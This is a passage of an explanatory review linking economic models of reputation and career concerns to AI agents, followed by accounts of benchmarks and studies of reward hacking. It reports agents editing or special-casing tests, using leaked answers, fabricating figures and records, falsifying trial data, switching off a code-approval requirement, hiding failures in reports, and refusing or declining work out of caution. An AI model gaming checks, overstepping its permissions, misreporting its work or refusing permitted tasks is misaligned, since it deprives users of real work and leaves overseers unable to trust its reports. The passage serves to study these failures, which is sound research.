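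An adviser of average confidence expects no change in reputation, because $0.625\times0.56+0.375\times0.40=0.50$. But an adviser who is only 50% sure expects it to fall to 0.48. Observers can't tell this adviser from more confident ones, so they judge a failure as if the project had looked more promising than it did. The adviser therefore proposes a project only if success is likely enough for the expected personal gain to make up for the expected loss of reputation. In this illustration that threshold is about 52.5%, so around 5% of all projects are worth doing but never proposed.

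Lukyanov and colleagues prove that an organisation can correct this caution more cheaply by paying the adviser after a failure than by paying a bonus for success. In their illustration, the organisation wants advisers to recommend any project with at least about a 51% chance of success. Either a bonus of 0.027 after each success or a payment of 0.028 after each failure would persuade an adviser whose project is right at that threshold. About 63% of the recommended projects succeed, so the organisation would pay the success bonus much more often, mostly to confident advisers who would have recommended their projects anyway. Paying for failures costs about 39% less. The argument doesn't require the adviser to dislike risk.

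The organisation can compensate advisers for failures without using money, either by guaranteeing their employment or by judging them on whether a decision was reasonable when they made it. It should also leave some of the caution in place. Getting advisers to recommend the last few projects would require more compensation after every failure, and those projects have almost even odds and are worth almost nothing.

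Internal review can replace part of the payment. A reviewer who stops some bad projects before launch spares the adviser a public failure, but if outsiders see the veto, they judge the adviser as they would after a failed launch. Outsiders can't tell a confidential veto from safe advice, so it does less damage to the adviser's reputation. This advantage holds only while advisers are still too cautious. In the illustration, a confidential reviewer who caught 5% of bad projects would be enough to remove the need for any payment.

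This remedy depends on demanding assumptions. The organisation has to keep its promise after an embarrassing failure, and the adviser has to value what it promises. If the organisation can freely lower the adviser's base salary to compensate, the cost advantage may disappear. The model also leaves out hidden effort, so it does not cover an adviser who becomes careless once failure is less painful. Most importantly, it assumes that the adviser knows no more about their own ability than anyone else does. Lukyanov and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Chen that advisers who privately know their ability may take too many risks instead of too few.

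*Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) uses a related model to show that making projects easier to carry out can also lead an expert to stay silent. The expert can release or withhold a certificate that a client needs before starting a project. Success requires both a sound project and enough effort from the client. Suppose good experts assess projects correctly 90% of the time, poor ones do so 60% of the time, and the two are equally common. If the client's effort gives a sound project only a 50% chance of succeeding, a failure lowers the expert's reputation from 0.50 to 0.44, because the client may be to blame. If the client works hard enough to make a sound project certain to succeed, a failure lowers it to 0.20. Success raises it to 0.60 in both cases.

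Cheaper effort can therefore lead the expert to withhold certificates permanently, after which new projects reveal nothing more about the expert's ability. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove only that this can happen, and their result requires a payoff that flattens as reputation rises. If the payoff rises in a straight line, the expert releases every certificate that a client would act on.

### The honest mechanic

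An agent can also damage its reputation by doing the right thing, if dishonest agents do the same thing for bad reasons. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a market in which this effect destroys all the value of trade. A mechanic serves a series of motorists, each of whom comes only once. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants what the motorist wants, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Motorists can look up which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not whether the cars needed them.

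In an invented example, the right repair is worth 100 to the motorist, the wrong one costs 300, and one mechanic in ten is dishonest.

1. An honest mechanic who always does the right repair is worth 100 to a motorist. A dishonest one is right half the time and costs the motorist 100 on average. Motorists therefore stay away once they think the mechanic is more likely than not to be dishonest.
2. Honest mechanics replace half of all engines and dishonest ones replace every engine, so each replacement looks suspicious. The probability of dishonesty rises from 10% to 18% after one replacement, 31% after two, 47% after three in a row and 64% after four. A fourth replacement would drive customers away for good.
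3. After three replacements in a row, an honest mechanic meets a fourth car that really needs an engine. Doing a tune-up instead is bad for the customer, and the mechanic dislikes it. But dishonest mechanics never do tune-ups, so a single one would prove the mechanic's honesty and keep the customers coming. With these figures, the mechanic prefers the useless tune-up if each future period matters at least 80% as much as the one before it.
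4. The fourth motorist can work this out. Even an honest mechanic will now do a tune-up whatever the car needs, which is wrong half the time and costs the motorist 100 on average. The fourth motorist stays away.
5. The third replacement is now the one that ends the business, so an honest mechanic will avoid it too, and the third motorist stays away. The same reasoning applies to the second motorist and then to the first.

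In this example, nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though nine in ten mechanics are honest and would do good work if nobody kept a record. This happens because honest mechanics fear looking like ones who sell unnecessary repairs, rather than because of the overselling customers usually worry about.

This complete collapse depends on the assumption that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Wolitzky explains that without it, motorists may hire the mechanic occasionally, but the value of the business to an honest mechanic still shrinks towards zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

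Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, worked out which features of the story matter. Customers must be free to stay away, and once they do, the mechanic cannot show them anything better. Any behaviour that would attract customers must also risk looking like that of a bad mechanic. Finally, the mechanic must be able to avoid the suspicious signal by doing something that makes customers worse off, such as the useless tune-up.

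The result fails if enough mechanics always do the right repair regardless of reputation. With the figures above, motorists would always come if more than half of all mechanics were like this. When both these reliable mechanics and dishonest ones are rare, the reliable ones must far outnumber the dishonest ones to prevent the collapse, because ordinary honest mechanics still want to prove that they aren't dishonest. Ely and Välimäki also found that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. The owner of a taxi fleet, for example, might keep using a suspect mechanic for a while to find out more.

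In *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, Sperisen (2018) found that showing motorists only the most recent periods of a mechanic's record does not solve the problem. If they can see many periods, bad signals make them stay away, later motorists see that nobody came and stay away in turn, and the market still fails. If they can see only a few, the mechanic has no reason to do useless tune-ups, but the record is too short to change anyone's decision. Sperisen found no length in between at which the record was both useful and harmless. A random sample of past periods did work when older periods were less likely to appear in it, and he suggested that review websites could do something similar.

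### Following the crowd

The mechanic avoids an action because bad mechanics take it, but people also copy actions because good performers take them. Hirshleifer (1993), in *Managerial Reputation and Corporate Investment Decisions*, grouped the two as "mimicry and avoidance". His review also describes how managers with reputations to build make short-term signs of success look better, and how they bring good news forward and delay bad news. A legal agent could time its results in the same way by hurrying its strong cases to judgment and letting its weak ones drag on.

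Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) showed that managers may protect their reputations by copying other managers' investments and ignoring their own information. Wolitzky gives a simple version with a financial adviser. Everyone starts out thinking that asset A is much more likely than asset B to be the right purchase. Smart advisers get accurate information, so they usually find that A is better, while less able advisers more often get misleading signals in favour of B. If all advisers reported honestly, recommending B would make an adviser look less able, so an adviser whose own research favours B has a reason to recommend A.

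*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which experts with high reputations are less likely to follow others, partly because their reputations can survive a bad outcome. The agent that had already succeeded once was in a similar position, since it could fail once without falling below the cutoff.

### Whether AI agents become cautious

These economists wrote about people and firms, so applying their work to AI agents is inference. The inference is most direct for an agent that reads its own record. An operator might tell the legal agent that its reputation is 0.50 and that the owner will replace it if its reputation falls below 0.30. The agent would then have the same information as the human adviser, but it might not care about being replaced. A researcher could give the same agent the same cases with the same odds, and vary only whether a failure would enter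 its record. If the agent declined more of the risky cases when failures counted, that would be good evidence of career concerns.

Needless refusals alone would be much weaker evidence that a model is protecting its reputation. A language model may refuse a harmless request because safety training made refusals more common, or because it is imitating cautious professionals in its training text. Agreement with the majority is just as hard to interpret, because a model that changes its answer after seeing others' answers may be protecting its reputation or may be using those answers as information.

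Training can make an agent cautious even if it knows nothing about its reputation. If the legal agent gains one point for a win, loses one for a defeat and gets nothing for declining, training will favour taking only cases with a better than even chance of winning, whereas the client wants it to take every case above 25%. In the earlier example, the agent would take the strongest six of the ten cases and earn the client 330 instead of 375. Reducing the penalty for a defeat to one third of a point, to match the client's costs, has roughly the same effect as the payment for failure has on the human adviser.

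An agent trained on its track record could also become too bold if a wrong answer is scored no worse than no answer. Kalai and colleagues argued that such scoring encourages guessing.

Selecting agents by a cutoff favours cautious ones regardless of how good they are. Suppose an owner has 1,000 agents, half of which always take the risky action and half of which always take the safe one, with good and poor agents equally common in both groups. After one round, 175 of the 500 risk-takers have failed and the owner retires them. The cautious agents all survive and now make up 61% of those left. Good agents are now 62% of the remaining risk-takers but still 50% of the cautious agents, so the owner has learned nothing about which cautious agents are good.

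AI agents can also build up a record faster than human professionals, because thousands of copies of one agent can work at the same time. Observers may soon have so many results that one more failure hardly changes their estimate of the agent's ability. In Holmström's model, this would weaken the agent's incentive to influence that estimate. A major update to the agent would make its old results less informative, and the incentive would return.

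## Raising the score without doing the task

An agent can protect its record while working on a case by avoiding risks. It can also do so by getting a good result through a method the client would reject. Most graders check only the result, so a program that passes its tests because it works gets the same score as one that passes because the agent rewrote the tests.

Suppose a pass earns 1 point and a fail earns nothing, and an agent has a shortcut that passes unless the grader notices it. The grader notices 30% of the time and then deducts a point, so the shortcut earns $0.7-0.3=0.4$ points on average. An honest attempt earns, on average, its probability of passing, so it scores better than the shortcut only on tasks the agent would pass more than 40% of the time. If the task is impossible, an honest attempt and an honest report that it can't be done both earn nothing.

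The agent doesn't have to work any of this out, because training strengthens whatever has been scoring well. On hard tasks, this will often be the shortcut, provided the agent tries it at least occasionally.

### Shortcuts on tasks with an honest solution

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on cleaning data, searching system logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing missing records. An agent could complete these tasks honestly. Each agent received a folder of files, a task description and tools for running programs. A grader that the agent could not access recomputed the correct answer. A separate set of rules searched the log of the agent's actions for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

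In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to pick out certain entries from a large log, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found a file of precomputed answers that the task description had not mentioned and copied them in two steps. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up plausible accuracy figures for a model it had never trained, after working out that the automatic check would accept them. The most common type of exploit was faking or skipping intermediate steps, at 31% of exploits, followed by using leaked answers, at 24%.

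The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training on text as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. After that initial training, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's rate was higher than V3's in all four groups of tasks, by 11.7 to 15.1 percentage points.

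This is good evidence that the later stage of training matters, but as Thaman acknowledges, it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The examples DeepSeek used to train V3 might have taught it restraint, and R1-Zero might cheat more partly because it wasn't trained on them. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. The rate rises from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, but those two models differ in even more ways.

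Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but left the same shortcuts available. A typical honest success took 23 steps instead of 12. Exploits became more common in all 13 models, with the rate rising from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An increase as small as Sonnet's could be chance, but a rise in every model is very unlikely to be. This is what the arithmetic above predicts when honest work becomes less likely to pass and the shortcut stays the same.

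Rates also jumped when Thaman linked five tasks in a row. Agents could check their own work on the first four, but the grader for the fifth used data they had never seen, so they couldn't tell whether their honest work was good enough.

Thaman made the shortcuts harder to use by restricting the files that agents could read, protecting the grader and checking each step more strictly. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that agents completed correctly hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. But agents may look for another shortcut when one is blocked. Rogero describes how developers of the Qwen models blocked certain ways of retrieving answers from GitHub, a site that hosts software, and found the agents trying other commands to get around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other organisations over the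 internet, apparently to cheat on their tests.

### Shortcuts in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) found much higher rates when the shortcut was in the data instead of the grading software. The researchers asked agents to build statistical models that made predictions from 50 measurements. The agents could check their score on a public test set as often as they liked. A hidden test set then showed whether the predictions worked on new data.

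One of the three tasks resembles predicting how much electricity different machines use. Sensor readings explain part of a machine's use, but the rest depends on something specific to each machine that the sensors don't measure. If the same machines appear in the training data and the public test, an agent can score very well by looking up each machine's past use. This doesn't help on the hidden test, which contains only new machines. In another task, the training data contains near-copies of the public test cases. The third task has nothing to learn because the correct labels are random.

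Across seven agents, AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated machines, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the other runs, its rate was 46.8%.

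The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data made honest prediction easier. This did not happen on the task with repeated machines, where looking up the answer remained the easiest way to get a high score.

The 57.1% figure probably overstates deliberate cheating. The judges were told to count ordinary optimisation as reward hacking if the final solution did well on the public test and badly on the hidden one. Looking up a machine's past use is a sensible method if future data will come from the same machines. The basic instructions also gave the agents no goal beyond the best possible score, so some agents may have been following them exactly.

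Half of the runs included an extra rule that warned against shortcuts such as relying on leaked information or duplicates. The judges classified 54.0% of those runs as reward hacking, compared with 60.2% of the runs without the rule. The 54.0% figure is the better measure of cheating because the rule clearly told those agents to avoid the shortcuts. The rule's effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3.

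Another AI judge looked for signs that the agents had recognised the shortcut. For six of the seven agents, it found them in at least 88% of the runs that both original judges had classified as hacking. But recognising the shortcut didn't always lead an agent to question it. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of these runs and questioned whether it was valid in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% but still submitted the solution.

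### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Disputes over what counts as cheating disappear if no honest solution can pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took coding problems from two existing collections and altered the tests to contradict the written task. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The instructions told agents to follow the written task, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. Any pass therefore meant the agent had broken its instructions.

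In one version of the tests, the researchers changed a single expected answer. In the other, they kept the right answer and added a test that required a different one, so no consistent program could pass both. On problems from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming puzzles with a changed answer, it passed only 2.9%.

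Some agents altered the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test and gave the answer needed to pass, interfered with how the test compared answers, or gave different answers when the same question was repeated. On tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models mostly altered the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on the short puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles with contradictory tests under the loosest instructions and on 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if the tests were wrong. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Instructions mattered less on the larger software problems, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time under looser instructions and 54% under strict ones.

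An agent that followed the strict instructions could not end the run by saying that a test was faulty. The software reported the failed test, and the agent had to keep going for a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then gave agents a way to flag the task for a human, which ended the run immediately. On the software problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks.

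Flagging a task earned no points, so pursuing a higher score can't by itself explain the drop. Having an acceptable way to finish the job may have influenced GPT-5 and o3 more than the prospect of a pass. Records of real work often have no entry for a faulty task. If a record contains only passes and failures, an agent that correctly refuses to continue looks the same as one that couldn't do the work.

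Restricting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them brought successful cheating close to zero but made agents worse at the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them kept most of the benefit of seeing them. Read-only access worked best on Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by altering tests, but agents could still cheat in other ways. Averaged over the models, giving agents several attempts raised the pass rate on the original software problems from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the contradictory versions from 33% to 38%.

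Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy problems than on impossible versions of hard ones, which conflicts with the idea that difficulty drives cheating. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a hard problem takes longer to understand, even for an agent that is only trying to cheat. In Thaman's experiment, by contrast, the honest work became harder while the shortcuts stayed the same. Together, the two results suggest that cheating depends on how hard the honest route is compared with the shortcut, not on how hard the task is overall.

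### Raising the price of an honest win

An agent that uses a shortcut may simply have misunderstood what its user would allow. Gerson and Aditya, two researchers in the MATS AI safety training programme, tested whether agents' cheating depends on the score by giving them a legitimate way to win and varying how many points they lost for using it. The agents played noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins. A win earned 10 points, and a draw or loss deducted 1. During the game, an agent could ask for a hint showing the best next move, but each hint deducted a fixed number of points. The agent could also cheat by interfering with the game's software.

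The instructions told agents to read the game's code first, which gave each a chance to notice the weaknesses. The agents also played and lost a practice game, so they had evidence that the opponent was strong. Gerson and Aditya ran 20 games at each hint price and recorded whether the agent first asked for a hint or tried to cheat.

As the point penalty for a hint rose, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro took hints less often and cheated more often, both roughly linearly. The same happened in chess. When the penalty was 11 points, these models almost never took a hint, since winning with one would leave them with $10-11=-1$, the same as losing. The agents were responding to the points, because the size of the penalty should have made little difference if they were cheating only out of confusion about the rules.

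However, the agents were not simply maximising points. An agent that cheats successfully keeps all 10 points, so one that cared only about its score would never give up points for a hint. Gerson and Aditya mention a bias against cheating as one possible explanation. Suppose an agent treats cheating as equivalent to losing 5 points. It will give up 3 points for a hint but will cheat if the hint requires 7. If this reluctance varies from one run to the next, cheating will rise gradually with the price of a hint, as it did in the experiment. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they describe their findings as preliminary.

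The smaller, weaker models o3-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B often asked for hints even when a hint would lose them 11 points and could not improve their result, so their choices are weak evidence of how much they valued the score.

Both o3 and GPT-5 also cheated more, and took more hints, after losing the practice game than after winning one against a weaker opponent. Telling the models that they had lost, without having them play, had almost no effect on o3 and a weaker effect on GPT-5 than a real loss. A researcher who only describes a task as difficult may therefore underestimate how often an agent will cheat once it has failed.

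### Targets stated in the instructions

In the hint experiment, the score was explicit, as it often is when employers set a target. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-4 the role of a stock trader at a simulated firm that badly needed better results. GPT-4 often traded on an insider tip, even though it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

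*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) has since tested such pressure more systematically, using 40 scenarios. In each, an agent has a job, ethical or legal rules, and a numerical target that it can't reach within the rules, or can reach more easily by breaking them. In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people. The database contains only 30, plus 25 people whose laboratory result of 10.5 is above the limit of 10.0. MiniMax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that these 25 results were probably data entry errors, and replaced them with lower numbers.

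Each scenario had two versions with the same files and rules. In the "mandated" version, the instructions ordered the agent to achieve the result, for instance to make sure an analysis showed statistical significance, but did not order it to break any rule. In the "incentivised" version, the instructions only described the benefit of the result, such as a better chance that a journal would accept the work.

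A later revision of the benchmark covers 12 models, several of them from 2026. Four AI models judged the runs, and none judged its own. The share of runs with a serious, intentional violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for nine of the 12 models.

The agents broke the rules only slightly more often when the instructions demanded the result (the mandated version) than when they only made it attractive (the incentivised version). In the 473 pairs of runs that the agents completed, the rates were about 34% and 29%. They broke the rules in both versions 109 times, only in the mandated version 50 times, and only in the incentivised version 30 times. Both versions included a target, so the experiment can't show how often the agents would have broken the rules without one.

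In 30 cases, an agent broke the rules only in the incentivised version. Li and colleagues call this "proactive deception" and suggest that a direct order sometimes triggers a model's training to refuse, while a softer incentive does not. The label is too strong for the evidence, because each model attempted each version only once. Some of these cases could be due to incidental differences in wording.

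The setting had a much larger effect than the order. The agents manipulated experimental data in 66.7% of runs when analysing it for a journal article, but in 4.5% when doing a very similar analysis for a grant renewal. Of the 11 models with any violations, seven judged at least 82% of their own violations to be unethical when the researchers showed them the runs later, so ignorance of the rules explains few of those seven models' violations.

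These rates come from a deliberate stress test, so they don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. No human checked the AI judges' decisions, although in 96.5% of cases at least three of the four judges agreed on whether a run was a violation.

### Winning by wearing down the other side

The legal agent could raise its win rate without breaking any rule by making the dispute so expensive that the opponent gives up. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated lawsuits in which AI agents could request documents, file motions, ask for penalties and offer to settle. Software enforced simplified rules of procedure, and a simulated judge ruled partly at random.

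Badhe measured harmful tactics with an exploit score, which rises when an agent inflates the other side's costs, burdens it with procedural work or pushes for a settlement despite a weak case, and falls when the judge penalises the agent. In one example, an agent repeatedly asked for documents and made settlement offers between requests. Each request was allowed, but together they kept adding to the opponent's costs.

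Two of the four agents were trained in the simulation, and neither was trained only to win cases. The first learned from the exploit score which general tactic to use, and GPT-4o then chose the specific move. The second used reinforcement learning, with a reward that added 0.20 for each unit of burden on the opponent, subtracted only 0.01 for each unit of its own cost or burden, and added or subtracted 5 for the final outcome of the case. Imposing 25 extra units of burden was therefore worth as much as the bonus for winning. The other two agents, GPT-4o alone and a program with fixed rules, had no training in the simulation.

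| Agent | Win rate | Exploit score, lenient judge | Exploit score, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 74% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Learned tactics with GPT-4o | 57% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43% | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Fixed rules | 25% | 23.2 | 25.1 |

The win rates in the table count a settlement as half a win. The agents with the highest exploit scores won the least, so wearing down the opponent was not a good way to win in this simulation. Badhe's results show that a win rate is a poor guide to how much damage an agent causes. They don't show that training on a score produced the harmful tactics, because the two untrained agents had far higher exploit scores than the two trained ones.

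The results are also less stable than the table suggests. In separate matches where every agent played every other, the agent with learned tactics beat all its opponents, while the reinforcement learning agent did better only against the fixed rules. The reported averages hardly change between the weakest penalties (24.6) and the strongest (25.7), although Badhe writes that stricter penalties reduce exploitation. The simulation has not been compared with real court cases.

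### Reading a record that contains cheating

When some results come from cheating, whoever keeps the record has to decide how to count them. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts that involved cheating. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on these tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same software, and that METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

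Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks, passes 35 honestly, fails 35 honestly and cheats on the other 30. Its success rate is 35% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded and 65% if they count as passes. Depending on the counting rule, tasks of this length could be beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it or well within it.

None of these rules measures how well the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed every task on which it cheated. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving out the cheated attempts inflates the success rate if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, just as leaving out declined cases can inflate a win rate.

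The record keeper also has to find the cheating first. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as monitors to look for cheating in the logs of agents that had passed impossible tasks. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on larger software problems. Some agents had given plausible technical reasons for code that contradicted the task, and the monitors accepted them. If 30 of an agent's 100 passes involve cheating and a monitor removes half of those 30, 15 of the remaining 85 passes, or about 18%, still involve cheating.

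Much of a strong record can come from cheating. Rogero describes an audit in which Cursor, a coding software company, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A customer who needed software for which no published solution existed would learn little from the model's success rate.

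### Whether more capable models cheat more

Greater ability could either increase or reduce cheating. A more capable agent can find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss, but it can also pass more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating. On impossible tasks only the first effect remains, because skill can't improve the chance of passing honestly. This may be one reason Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating among stronger models. In the Claude family, however, newer models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

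Studies of other tasks disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally did, except for the GPT models. *SpecBench*, a 2026 benchmark of long programming tasks, found less reward hacking among more capable models. When Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors, the rate of violations rose in four families and fell in five. Only the increases for Grok, from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT, from 6.3% to 21.2%, were clearly larger than chance.

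Ability alone can't explain why some models cheat more than others. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks and o3 completed 87.9%, yet Opus used no exploits on the standard versions, while o3 had an exploit rate of 11.8%. Differences in training probably account for much of this gap. Developers also tend to give stronger models harder work, so a model that cheats less on any given task could still cheat more in actual use.

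Results also depend on the kind of test, so a clean result on one is weak evidence about the others. Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in Li and colleagues' scenarios. But Claude Opus 4.6, released between them, had the highest rate of shortcut use of any agent in Prasad and colleagues' tests. An agent that leaves the grading software alone and obeys explicit rules may still use a shortcut in its data.

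## Hiding failures and overstating success

After a case is over, an agent can still protect its record through what it reports. Suppose the legal agent had to file an additional claim for its client and missed the deadline. The client never knew the claim was available. The agent can admit the mistake, or it can report that it filed everything on time and hope nobody checks.

Let $F$ be what an admitted failure costs the agent, for example in lost reputation. If the agent makes a false success claim instead, somebody discovers the truth with probability $d$, and the agent then pays $K$ in total. The false claim costs $dK$ on average, so concealment pays when

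$$dK<F.$$

With $F=1$ and $K=5$, the agent does better by hiding a mistake whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. If there is a 10% chance that the client will hear about the missing claim from another lawyer, the agent loses 0.5 on average by hiding the mistake and 1 by admitting it. If the agent had missed the deadline for the client's main claim, the court and the opponent would almost certainly have noticed, and the agent would have lost nearly 5 on average by hiding the mistake.

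The inequality leaves out the client's loss. Suppose the additional claim is worth 100, and the court would accept a late filing 60% of the time if the agent asked within a week. A prompt admission then has an expected value of 60 to the client, who loses that if the agent hides the mistake to save itself half a point.

### How a harsher penalty can hide more failures

An owner who wants fewer missed deadlines might double the penalty for admitting a missed deadline, from 1 to 2. If $K$ stays at 5, concealment then lowers the agent's expected penalty whenever the chance of discovery is below 40%.

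Suppose that many copies of the agent miss a total of 100 deadlines a year, and that the chance of a hidden failure being discovered is spread evenly across the failures, from 0 to 100%. Under the old penalty, the agents hide the 20 failures that are hardest to discover. About two of these are discovered anyway, so the record shows 82 failures and 18 stay hidden. If the new penalty makes the agents more careful, they might miss only 80 deadlines but hide 32 of them. About six of these are discovered, so the record shows 54 failures and 26 stay hidden.

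Recorded failures have fallen by a third, but total failures have fallen by only a fifth, and hidden failures have increased. The owner sees only the record, and so would probably think the new penalty had worked better than it did.

If an owner retires an agent after one admitted failure, the agent has nothing more to lose by lying. $F$ then equals $K$, and concealment is the agent's better option at any discovery rate below 100%. The owner could instead raise $K$, but this works poorly for failures that leave little trace. If discovery is 1% likely, $K$ has to be more than 100 times $F$ to deter concealment. A penalty that large would also severely punish an agent that sincerely but wrongly believed it had filed the claim.

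### Learning to conceal without calculating

Training can produce the same behaviour in an agent that never weighs the costs. Suppose a grader reads the agent's final report and gives 1 point for a success it believes, nothing for an admitted failure and −4 for a false claim it catches. Compared with a believed success, an admission loses 1 point and a caught false claim loses 5, so $F$ and $K$ are the same as before. On average, a false claim earns

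$$(1-d)-4d=1-5d.$$

If the grader catches 10% of false claims, a false claim earns 0.5 points on average and an honest admission of failure earns none, so training makes false claims more common. As with shortcuts, training strengthens the habit even if the agent makes false claims only occasionally, perhaps by mistake.

### Error, omission, overstatement and falsification

A false report can therefore come from planning, habit or a simple mistake. The labels below distinguish these causes, with the missed deadline as the example.

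| Label | What the agent does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Reports the claim as filed after misreading a receipt for another document | Something in the log that the agent could have misread |
| Omission | Lists the documents it filed and leaves out the missing one | The failure appears in the log, and the client would want to know about it |
| Overstatement | Says it has confirmed the filing when it never checked | The report goes beyond the checks in the log |
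| Deliberate falsification | Invents a receipt number to hide the missed deadline | The agent had the true information and misreported it in order to mislead |

Transluce, an AI research lab, studied real programming sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026). The paper includes a detailed guide to judging agents' reports to users. The test is whether a user who read only the agent's messages would be misled about something the agent's own logs showed accurately. In one case of omission, an agent was working on a software project that required another person to approve changes. It told the user only that its tests had passed and that it was merging the changes. It then switched off the approval requirement, merged its work and switched the requirement back on.

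Another agent had to interview a user about a planned product and save the answers for other agents to follow. The interview tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent wrote down a specific choice for each question and saved these choices as the user's decisions. Transluce's guide treats this as fabrication rather than misreading, because the answers were empty.

Even fabrication doesn't prove intent to deceive. The clearest evidence would be an agent noting the failure in its reasoning and then reporting success. Without that evidence, several explanations remain possible. *Why do models task game* investigates whether false completion claims and similar behaviour reflect a real tendency to do what the user doesn't want, a crude habit, or a mistaken attempt to do what the user does want.

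Experiments could help separate these explanations. If an agent starts reporting its failures once its instructions say that the user wants to hear about them, it had probably misunderstood what the user wanted. If it reports more failures only when it learns that somebody will check its work, the chance of discovery seems to affect what it reports.

### Apparent-success-seeking

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described a broad pattern of misleading reports by AI models. He called it apparent-success-seeking, meaning behaviour that makes work look successful rather than succeed. The models he used, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, oversold their results, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks they also cheated fairly often, without making this clear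 in their reports.

In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow operation, and to allow interruptions at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added no support for interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it hadn't.

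In a similar example, a model ran a script to set up some new computers, saw errors showing that the script had failed, and reported that the job was done. Another model merged several solutions without clearly mentioning that one got its high score by cheating. Both admitted the problem once he asked. In the table's terms, these are mostly omissions and overstatements.

Greenblatt wrote that he hadn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but one of his own examples comes close. He set up his software so that Opus 4.5 could stop only after writing a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. The model sometimes wrote the statement when it was untrue, and he called this clearly a lie. It's unclear whether the model meant to deceive him or treated the statement as just the text it had to enter to end the session.

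He saw these problems mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program cannot easily check, often when agents worked on their own for long periods. He expected far fewer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved.

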